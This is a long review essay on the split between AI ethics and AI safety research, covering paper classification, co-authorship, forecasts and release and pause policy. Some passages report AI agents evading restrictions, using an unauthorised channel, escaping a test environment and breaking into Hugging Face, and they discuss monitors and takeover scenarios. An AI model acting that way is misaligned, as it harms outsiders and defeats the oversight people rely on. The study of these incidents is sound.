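*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI ethics and AI safety papers, covering 3,555 papers up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings since 2018 of AIES and FAccT, the two main AI ethics conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh started from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed safety work and added papers and preprints from 35 research organisations and some individual researchers, giving 1,780 safety papers in total.

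Each paper received two scores from 1 to 4. *Engagement* measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. *Integration* measures how far it combines both fields' concerns in one framework. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, and the combinations of high and low scores give four modes.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
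|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% (24) | 2.71% (48) |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% (21) | 2.14% (38) |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% (26) | 0.34% (6) |

Across both fields, 95.4% of papers fall under disengagement. Open confrontation is more than four times as common in ethics papers as in safety papers. Some ethics researchers argue, for instance, that attention to future existential threats obscures the harm that existing systems do. But only 32 papers in the collection are confrontational, so the quarrel that newspapers have covered since 2023 hardly appears in the research literature.

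The scores are good evidence that the two fields seldom discuss each other, but poor evidence of "disengagement", which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tension between the fields. A paper on errors in facial recognition that never mentions existential risk gets the same low scores as one that refuses to discuss it. The scoring rules were also strict, giving an ethics paper about alignment the lowest engagement score unless it addressed safety research as a field. Most papers on any subject ignore neighbouring subjects, and nobody can tell whether 95.4% is unusually high without the same figure for another pair of fields, such as computer vision and robotics.

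### A language model as classifier

GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI language model, assigned the scores after reading each paper's title, abstract and full text. To check its work, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves. These were the 172 papers that the model had first placed in the three rarer modes and 100 chosen at random from the disengaged ones. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

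κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of scores on which the two judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The first comparison gave a mediocre kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. The two researchers then read the model's reasons wherever its scores differed from theirs, and changed their own scores if they found the reasons convincing. After these changes, kappa rose to 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration.

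The second pair of figures is weak evidence of the model's accuracy. Only the humans reconsidered, and they did so after reading an argument for the model's answer, so agreement could hardly have fallen. A fluent justification can also persuade a reader of a wrong score. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe their check as independent, but only the first round was.

This matters little for the 95.4% figure. Even if the sample of 100 disengaged papers had contained no mistakes, it could not rule out an error rate of about 3%. At that rate, the model would have missed around 100 papers that belong in the rarer modes, and disengagement would still be above 92%. The counts for the rarer modes are much less certain, since another 100 papers would increase their total by more than half. If the labels are right, the gap between 26 confrontational ethics papers and 6 confrontational safety papers is too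 large to be due to chance.

Any paper with high engagement and low integration also counts as "radical" confrontation, even a courteous and careful critique. A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, recorded the position that each of the 163 papers in the rarer modes took on particular risks and remedies. It found that the authors contested a risk or remedy in only 1.4% of 1,254 judgements. Nobody compared these judgements with a human reader's, so the model may have missed some disagreement, but the figure does not suggest widespread conflict between the two fields.

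### Problems of their own and problems in common

One of the two researchers used titles and abstracts to sort all the papers by the risks and remedies they discuss. Concerns found almost only in ethics papers include racial disparities, facial recognition, software that manages workers, data collected without consent, and automated decisions that people cannot appeal. Remedies distinctive to these papers include designing systems with the people they affect and making institutions more open about how they use AI.

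Safety papers address a distinct set of risks, including outsiders who tamper with an agent's reward signals, systems that improve themselves, AI agents that collude, and models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached an answer. Mechanistic interpretability and the monitoring of written reasoning are proposed as remedies almost entirely in safety papers, which are also almost the only ones that try to imagine the world after AGI.

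The fields also share a good many problems, though they approach them differently.

| Shared problem | Typical work in AI ethics | Typical work in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Models that nobody can interpret | Explanations that let people understand and act on an automated decision | Examining a model's inner workings to monitor and control it |
| Unreliable benchmarks | Tests of fairness and equal outcomes | Tests of weak performance, misuse and uncontrollable abilities |
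| Poor governance | Liability and accountability | Technical reliability over a system's lifetime |
| Opaque training data | Copyright, and illegal or abusive content | What models memorise and how well they generalise |
| Human values | Finding out what different people value | Learning preferences from people's behaviour and feedback |

When the two fields work separately, one can adopt a solution that worsens a problem the other studies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding by Weidinger and colleagues (2021) that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models can bias the models against marginalised groups. A team that measured only toxicity would consider such a method successful and miss the bias.

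The few papers that connect the two fields rarely deal with engineering of this kind. Around 20% of disengaged papers concern robustness and resistance to attack, compared with none of the 59 bridging papers. Bridging papers concentrate on values, and 31% are about moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. The wording of safety and ethics papers has grown more similar over the years, with safety papers changing more. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that some of this may come from AI writing tools, which make everyone's prose more similar.

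### Who publishes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined whether safety and ethics researchers work together, which they could do even if they ignored each other's ideas in print. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, using lists of safety and ethics keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 relevant papers by 20,690 authors. They classed papers with only safety keywords as purely safety, those with only ethics keywords as purely ethics, and the rest as mixed. The two pure groups were nearly equal in size (2,874 and 2,959 papers), and 9.5% of papers were mixed.

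Their main measure of separation is *homophily*, the share of co-author links that join two people in the same field:

homophily = links within a field ÷ all links

Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same group. With two groups of similar size, random pairing would give about 50%.

The true separation is probably smaller than that, because the authors' labels come from the same papers as the links between them. When two people write a safety paper together, it links them and also makes both more likely to be labelled as safety authors. By Roytburg and Miller's definitions, a purely safety author and a purely ethics author could never have shared a paper, because it would have to be purely safety and purely ethics at once. The 17% of links that cross between the fields must therefore involve some of the mixed authors, who were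 assigned to one field or the other.

Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks whose labels they had shuffled at random. Shuffling removes the built-in similarity between co-authors, so the comparison cannot correct for that similarity. A fairer test would label each author using only the papers they wrote without the co-author in question. Of these 4,564 authors, 51% were labelled mixed, which suggests that many people work on both subjects, although a few keywords were enough for an author to be labelled this way.

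Authors with the most co-authors connect the two fields. The top 1% lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics, and the top 5% lie on 88.1%. (The paper's abstract gives a similar figure for 5% of papers, but the results give it for authors.) Roytburg and Miller conclude that the connection is fragile and depends on a few brokers. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of the chains, because these authors connect almost everyone in the network, whatever their field.

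Chains of up to five co-authors connect only 16.9% of safety and ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. This is stronger evidence of separation, but the labelling problem affects it too, and the gap is moderate. Co-authorship also can't show why people stay apart. One possible reason is that AI safety is a community with its own way of judging knowledge, as Ahmed and colleagues describe it. Another is that the two fields have separate conferences and departments.

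### The argument that catastrophe is a distraction

The best-known complaint against safety research is that it distracts from present harm. Critics argue that money, talent and public attention are limited, and that warnings about extinction take a share that would otherwise have gone to problems such as discrimination. In their view, those problems already hurt people, often people with little power, who must wait for justice while others prepare for dangers that may never come. A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editorial called stories about existential risk fearmongering and asked for serious discussion of "actual risks". The UK House of Lords also said that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global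 Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, though its committee accepted that catastrophe could not be ruled out.

Vivid stories may attract more attention than the danger warrants. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that thought experiments about AGI are easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

The weakest step in the distraction argument is the claim that attention to catastrophe would otherwise have gone to present harms. A blog post from the safety side, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, holds that people should generally assume such claims are false. For example, if fear of extinction persuaded a parliament to set up an AI regulator, and the regulator also investigated biased hiring software, that fear would have helped people harmed in the present. But a foundation with a fixed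 AI budget can give more to safety only by giving less to something else. Whether the distraction argument holds therefore depends on whether the resource can grow.

Another reply is that the two concerns don't compete. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harm from existing systems can make other existential risks worse, for example by damaging the social and political institutions that would have to deal with them. Someone who cares only about human survival would then have a reason to support work on present harm. The paper proposes ways this might happen but doesn't estimate how likely they are, so it can't be used to decide how much of a safety budget should go to such work.

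According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers complain in turn that ethics researchers call for justice or inclusiveness without specifying what an engineer should change in a model or its training. Neither this complaint about practicality nor the ethics researchers' complaint about priorities depends on a prediction of when AGI will arrive.

### Testing for distraction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the distraction argument on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short summaries about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences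 in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how serious each would be.

Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

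| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Experiment | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Their likelihood | 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

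The P-values are adjusted for the many comparisons Hoes and Gilardi made. Five of the six changes are increases, but only one is clearly more than chance. The sixth is a fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact in the second experiment, with a P-value just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The third experiment was larger and showed no such fall. Judging from its published P-value, a drop of more than about 0.2 points looks unlikely. Overall, the results count against the idea that reading about catastrophe makes people care less about present harm.

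These experiments don't settle the argument about resources, however. Participants can rate both dangers highly, while a minister or a foundation has to choose which to prioritise. Participants also read five headlines once, which is a much weaker influence than years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly says that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also reports the opposing argument, by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

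There is even less evidence that worry about existential risk distracts researchers from present harms. In the UCL survey, only about 3% named existential risk as their main worry, so few can be too absorbed by it to notice anything else. Roytburg and Miller's collection also has nearly equal numbers of safety and ethics papers, so safety has not pushed ethics out of the major conferences. But two of their 12 conferences specialise in ethics, and counting papers can't show how many ethics papers researchers would have written if nobody had funded safety. Grant records would be a better test. If the argument is right, when foundations begin to fund AI safety, their grants for work on present harms should fall relative to those of similar foundations that don't fund safety.

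### How much of the split concerns the future

People often describe the two fields as "near-term" and "long-term", which suggests that they disagree mainly about time. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that these labels run together four separate choices:

- *Capabilities*: whether to study current systems or much more advanced ones.
- *Impacts*: whether to study immediate effects or effects far in the future.
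- *Certainty*: whether to prefer problems that people understand well or accept speculative ones.
- *Extremity*: whether to study harm on any scale or give priority to the largest.

All four are matters of degree, and a researcher can combine them in ways that neither label fits. For example, someone might ask whether the programs that now decide who gets welfare payments will entrench inequality for generations, which is a question about the long-term impact of current capabilities. Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers have neglected questions like this because the questions don't fit clearly into either camp.

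The labels also lead people to answer arguments that nobody made. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned that superhuman AI could threaten humanity. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on such AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone conclude that Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed more about whether work on the problem today was important and likely to achieve anything than about when superhuman AI would arrive.

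Moral views can also determine researchers' priorities without any forecast. DAIR, for example, is committed to people whom technology already harms. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the similar example of a belief that the worst-off should come first. They also recognize that forecasts can matter, since preparing for advanced AI seems much more urgent to someone who expects very fast or discontinuous progress.

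Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite Raji and colleagues (2022) for a criticism from the ethics side, that fear of losing control of AI presumes abilities that deployed systems often lack. On this view, the pressing danger is a product that doesn't do what its seller claims. For example, a fraud detector that wrongly accuses people of cheating on their benefits does harm because it works badly, and people can work out what to do about it without a theory of superintelligence.

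The criticism dates from 2022, and systems have become far more capable since. The AI agents that Cotra describes, which lie and work around safeguards to finish a task, have some of the abilities that safety researchers worry about. But a welfare office can still buy a cheap program that does not work, however good the best models become. Both worries can be justified because they are about different systems.

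If different forecasts were the main source of division, the researchers who engage most closely with the other field should often argue about the future. GPT-6.1 Sol found substantial discussion of how to anticipate or describe catastrophe in 40 of the 91 bridging and confrontational papers, so the subject is common, but it is absent or minor in more than half of them.

Disagreement about methods may matter more. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers from both fields and neighbouring ones, asking them to rate four risks, including human extinction, biased decisions and the loss of human skills. Technical, sociotechnical and governance researchers largely agreed on how severe each risk was. Governance researchers thought the risks were more imminent than the other two groups did, but technical and sociotechnical researchers did not differ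 on how imminent they were.

Technical and sociotechnical researchers did disagree about how to study the risks. Both groups preferred studies with human participants to methods such as automated benchmarks, but sociotechnical researchers preferred them more strongly. The technical group also collaborated across disciplines the least. One interviewee described a colleague who wanted to go back to benchmarks after large studies of people, because a benchmark gives a good result in a few months. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, so their sample probably lacks the people least willing to talk to the other side. Among those who are willing, training and the kinds of evidence they prefer seem to divide researchers more than their views of the dangers do.

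### Cooperation without agreement on forecasts

If much of the split has little to do with the future, researchers may not need to agree on forecasts before they cooperate. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow the idea of an *incompletely theorized agreement* from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people support the same practical measure for different reasons, without resolving their disagreement about those reasons. Agreements of this kind helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

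Stix and Maas think this approach suits cases where a dispute is unlikely to be resolved soon and a shared problem is urgent. Disagreements over AI forecasts seem to meet the first condition, since forecasters' views changed little after eight weeks of structured argument in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. The urgency of the shared problem is more open to dispute, and Stix and Maas acknowledge that they are assuming it.

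Disinformation is one of their examples. Researchers concerned with present harms want to stop AI-generated falsehoods from distorting public debate, and those concerned with the far future want a society that can still reason well when more powerful systems arrive, so both can support the same rules. Both can also support limits on AI that covertly steers what people see and believe. The first group sees such AI as a threat to personal autonomy today, and the second worries that it could one day let a single generation impose its values on all later ones. These policies remain useful even if forecasts turn out wrong, because they don't depend on AI reaching a particular level.

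Some historical evidence supports the idea that division among researchers is harmful. Stix and Maas contrast the bitter public dispute over nanotechnology in 2003, which reduced the field to a caricature, with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on standards for work with recombinant DNA. A few chosen cases can't show that unity caused the better outcome, and recombinant DNA may have been an easier subject to agree on.

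The main objection to joint work is that it can hide important differences between the fields. Suppose both fields campaign for independent audits of AI companies and win, but the auditors have time for only one thorough test. Ethics researchers want them to examine hiring software for discrimination, while safety researchers want them to find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon. The campaign succeeded because nobody asked which test the auditors should run, and the two groups now have to fight over it.

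Stix and Maas foresee this and warn that such agreements are brittle, can cut short a discussion that might have led both sides to a better policy, and may settle on phrases such as "responsible AI development" that commit nobody to anything. They propose agreeing only on specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named tests. In the audit example, the allies would then have found out before the campaign began whether they could agree on how to divide the auditors' time.

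Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are similarly cautious. They recommend joint work on particular problems but leave open whether to merge the communities or reconcile their philosophies. They argue that some disagreements reflect legitimate differences in values that a healthy field should keep. They also grant that confrontation can be useful because it can expose whose evidence counts and how money influences the debate. An interviewee in Bo and colleagues' study said that even at a conference meant for both sides, "the safety groups have money and presence". Merging under those conditions might leave ethics researchers with less influence than they have now.

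Roytburg and Miller go further and want a single discipline, on the grounds that a truly safe system must be just and a just system must be controllable. The claim about safety is doubtful unless it is true by definition. A government could persecute a minority with a surveillance system that obeys its operators perfectly and resists every attack. Ethics researchers would have good reason to object to that system even if safety researchers had completely solved the control problem.

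Their practical proposals don't depend on that claim. One is a benchmark that a model passes only if it treats different groups of people fairly and resists *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards. Researchers could use it whatever they expect from AGI, and it could reveal where a safeguard against one harm causes another, as with the filters for toxic speech.

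## How forecasts divide researchers over releasing, restricting and pausing AI

Researchers who disagree about AGI can still use the same tests for fairness and jailbreaks, but they find it harder to agree on what a company should do with a powerful new model. Releasing it, restricting it and pausing work on its successor each make sense under some forecasts and look reckless or wasteful under others.

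Checking AI before release has had wide support for years. In a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, a majority of 524 machine-learning researchers wanted institutions to review work for possible harm before publication. Schuett and colleagues asked 51 experts about 50 practices in 2023, and 98% agreed that companies trying to build AGI should assess a model's risks before deployment, test it for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders audit it. This agreement leaves open how bad the results must be before a company withholds a model, and whether it should stop training while its rivals continue.

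### Two forecasts and the policies built on them

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a story about how people might lose control of AI. In the story, AI starts 2027 doing research tasks under human direction, then runs whole research programmes, and then improves itself faster than anyone can follow. The leading company has reason to suspect that its systems have the wrong goals, but it fears that China will overtake it if it stops to find out. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, say the scenario ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

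Kokotajlo's team expects AI to advance quickly and humans to lose control of it at the same time, so the first serious failure might be impossible to undo. Safeguards would then have to exist before the system does. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in 2026, describes what the team thinks should happen instead. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement and verify that both comply. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade spent solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely.

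In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing an AI method from building products with it and from changing how people work. Each step has its own limits on how fast it can happen. A hospital, for example, can't let a program make decisions about patients as soon as it passes an exam, because mistakes can cause serious harm and staff have to learn where the program fails. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these limits outside the laboratory to hold even if AI automates much of AI research.

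Narayanan and Kapoor's view of control follows from this slower pace. They argue that people decide how much authority to give a system and can take it back if the system performs badly. Companies and regulators can also use audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs, so safety doesn't depend on aligning the model perfectly. The two researchers expect many jobs to consist largely of supervising AI.

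They therefore recommend *resilience*, reducing harm by strengthening society's defences instead of restricting who can build or obtain AI. Their example is *phishing*, in which criminals send fake emails to steal passwords. A request for a model to write a persuasive email usually doesn't show whether the email is for a sales campaign or a fraud, but an email provider can check the sender, links and number of recipients. Restrictions on access would have to become stricter as AI of a given capability became less expensive to build. They would also give a few companies more power and make everyone depend on the same few models, so one flaw could affect everyone.

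Resilience works less well when an attack can spread faster than the defence. Software companies can often repair a weakness within days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. Resilience would fail if AI became better than human defenders at every kind of defence. Restrictions are a poor choice if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that superintelligence isn't coming, because people would give up competition and open research to prevent something that wouldn't happen anyway.

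*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project, identified self-improvement as the team's biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. The team expected AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and to become capable enough through it to overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that better technical design can't remove those limits, but they acknowledged that they were more likely to be wrong if such a loop began.

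### What both sides accept

In November 2025, the two groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It followed a two-day workshop where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft, and the others revised it until they agreed it represented their views.

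Both groups use "strong AGI" for systems that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI will remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that its arrival within the next decade would not be normal at all. Kokotajlo's median forecast for its arrival was 2030, Thomas Larsen's 2033 and Eli Lifland's 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it any time soon, and thought people would still outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

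They also agree on many practices. Because nobody has solved alignment even for current systems, they think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and build controls that work even if it is. Current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres and government decisions. Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should test models during and after training, and the law should protect whistleblowers and outside safety researchers. Governments need enough technical staff to understand what companies are doing.

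Both groups want governments to watch for AI that is rapidly improving itself in secret. Kokotajlo's team thinks this could be the start of a takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would lead to superintelligence, but they agree that secrecy would prevent oversight. Both groups also think AI's spread through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders can use AI against cyberattacks.

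Some of their shared predictions already look doubtful. They expected AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but by July 2026 one of OpenAI's internal models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. They also thought AI would not work alone for long periods before strong AGI, but OpenAI now describes models that can act on their own for days or weeks. Lifland has also changed his forecasts a great deal. He gave 2035 as his median for strong AGI, and a year later he and his colleagues saw a substantial chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

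None of this weakens the case for audits or whistleblower protection. The list has held up better than the predictions because few of its items depend on when powerful AI arrives. But it leaves out the questions that depend most on timing, including whether to pause development and whether companies should publish the weights of powerful models, the numbers that would let anyone run and modify them. Kokotajlo's team expects controls other than alignment to fail once AI is far more capable than people, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect those controls to provide much of the protection.

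### OpenAI's reasons for releasing and withholding models

OpenAI has said that a revised forecast changed its release policy. In 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, because of concerns about malicious use. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published six years later, explains that decision. The company had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump from systems that solved toy problems to systems that changed the world. If so, weak systems would reveal little about the dangerous one, and "practicing for the AGI moment is the only thing we can do". OpenAI therefore treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power.

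By 2025 OpenAI saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is continuous, a company can learn how to make its next model safe by watching people use the current one. OpenAI calls this *iterative deployment*. It also gives society time to adapt, so OpenAI concluded that, on this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The company said that people's reactions to the release of ChatGPT depended on how they expected AI to progress. Those who expected a sudden jump thought the release harmed AGI safety, while those who expected continuous progress saw a chance to learn.

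Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. Brundage, who had worked on the release, argued that it was already iterative deployment, since OpenAI published larger versions in stages during 2019 and shared what it learned at each one. If he is right, the company's caution did not depend on expecting a jump. OpenAI seems to have revised its account since then, changing "disproportionate" caution to "outsized" and "didn't release the model" to "initially didn't release", judging by the earlier version that thezvi quoted in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*.

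OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff trying out a model built for long tasks found that it kept looking for ways around its restrictions, which existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited use. When it replayed earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and it judged the cases they missed to be minor. OpenAI concluded that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

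A much more serious incident happened in July, when OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that, according to METR, about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 took part in the break-in. In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to deploy and kept its largest planned training run on hold, saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In September, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, it dropped plans to release the successor to its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, after the successor did worse in safety tests.

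These events support only part of OpenAI's reasoning. Limited use revealed failures that tests had missed, and the company used them to improve its safeguards. But in 2025 it had defended public release, which, unlike a trial among a company's own staff, lets outsiders find problems and gives society time to adapt. The Hugging Face attack also showed that an AI system can harm outsiders during testing, before anyone has decided whether to release it.

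Learning from each model also takes time, even if progress is smooth. Suppose a company needs six months to deploy a model, find out how it fails and build safeguards. If the length of task AI can manage doubles every six months, the company will be applying those safeguards to a model that can manage tasks twice as long. If it doubles every two months, the tasks will be eight times as long, and what the company learned from the old model may no longer apply. Someone who expects smooth progress could therefore still have good reason to favor slowing AI development.

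In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI said that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance between benefits and risks shifted, and in its 2025 post it foresaw limiting some models to trusted users. Holding back the successor to Astra is consistent with those statements, so it doesn't show that OpenAI has returned to expecting a sudden jump.

Forecasts do not explain all of OpenAI's restraint. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had to delay the full release of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, and divide access into tiers after US officials objected to its capabilities. The Hugging Face attack would have been a reason for caution at any company, whatever its view of AGI.

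OpenAI's *Research acceleration* states that the company's recorded working time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, and that it grew significantly faster after the company responded to the attack. Some of the increase came from new staff, but existing researchers also moved to safety work. These are the company's own figures, and they can't show whether researchers moved because they had changed their minds or because managers had reassigned them.

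### Interviews about automating AI research

Researchers disagreed about AI self-improvement well before the summer of 2026. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Nine worked or studied at universities, seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had left such companies. The others came from nonprofits and the rest of industry. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, often because it would speed up all the other risks.

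The interviewees largely agreed on the first steps. Seventeen described AI as first helping people to program, and then gradually doing research by itself. After that, staff at frontier companies mostly expected incremental improvements to be enough, while academics more often saw obstacles that would need new ideas. Fifteen interviewees distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce an idea that changes a whole field, partly because even experts can't recognise one in advance. Sixteen interviewees gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, but only two clearly dismissed the possibility that AI could improve itself repeatedly.

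The split between companies and universities may come from evidence, culture or money. Company staff had watched from the inside as models improved quickly, and their leaders encouraged them to discuss AI self-improvement. Academics said that a colleague who raised it could seem like a crank. Some interviewees pointed out that believers leave universities to join the companies, and others that the companies have to impress investors. There were too few interviewees to separate these influences.

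Of the 20 interviewees who answered clearly, half expected companies to keep their best research systems private, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on factors such as the company or the government. Selling such a system would help a company's rivals and use up computing power that it could spend on its own research, but the company would need revenue to satisfy its investors. Those who expected secrecy were more likely to worry about oversight, which makes sense because the public can't learn from a model that companies keep secret.

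The interviewees were divided over *red lines*, limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments when AI crosses them. Some objected that a precise limit, such as a score on a test, may have little to do with the danger, while a vague one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to enforce. Others doubted that anyone could check compliance without extreme surveillance. Timing was also a problem because a limit set too early could block useful work and one set too late would be worthless. A former employee of a frontier company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because a simple rule is crude but hard to get around by arguing.

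There was much more support for transparency. Field and colleagues conclude that almost all the interviewees favoured measures such as compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its research. The detailed results only partly support this. Five people clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, often without being asked about it, and the others may have supported it alongside red lines or said little on the subject. Part of the appeal seems to be that reporting requirements give governments useful information whichever forecast turns out to be right. One company researcher feared that AI might pass a limit without much happening, so that a ban would have stopped progress for nothing.

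Field and colleagues compared opinions on red lines by employer, not by forecast, so the interviews don't show whether people who expected rapid self-improvement were more in favour of limits. The sample is also skewed towards people who take the subject seriously. The team looked for researchers who had published on self-improvement. Only 25 of the 182 people it invited agreed to take part, and it found ten of those 25 through contacts and recommendations. It used the language model Claude to sort some of the answers into positions. The interviews are a better guide to the arguments than to how many researchers accept them.

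### The dispute over pace in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter asks for preparation, not for a slowdown now, so even someone who saw only a 10% chance that AI would soon advance dangerously fast could sign it. Signing was also not a big departure for the field, since about 40% of researchers in the UCL survey had already opposed developing AI as quickly as possible.

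The letter says that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each act in their own interest both end up worse off. A simple model shows where forecasts come in. Suppose two companies can each race or slow down. A company that races against a slower rival takes an advantage worth g from it, and if both race, these advantages cancel out. Each company that races also adds a probability p of a catastrophe that would cost each of them D. A company then gains by racing, whatever its rival does, if:

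g > p × D

With g = 10, D = 1,000 and p = 0.5%, the expected cost p × D is 5. The results for company A and company B, in that order, are:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 0, 0 | −15, +5 |
| A races | +5, −15 | −10, −10 |

Each company does better by racing, but both end up with −10 when they could have had 0. If p were 2%, the expected loss would be 20, and each company would slow down without any agreement. If p were zero, neither would have a safety reason to slow down. The case for coordination is therefore strongest between these extremes, when companies see a real danger but not one large enough to outweigh their fear of falling behind. Much of the harm from a catastrophe would also fall on the public, so companies may keep racing at a level of risk that society would reject.

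Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, relied on a more urgent forecast in September. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-level access, common standards and limits on speed among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first. Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that the United States would keep its lead during a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

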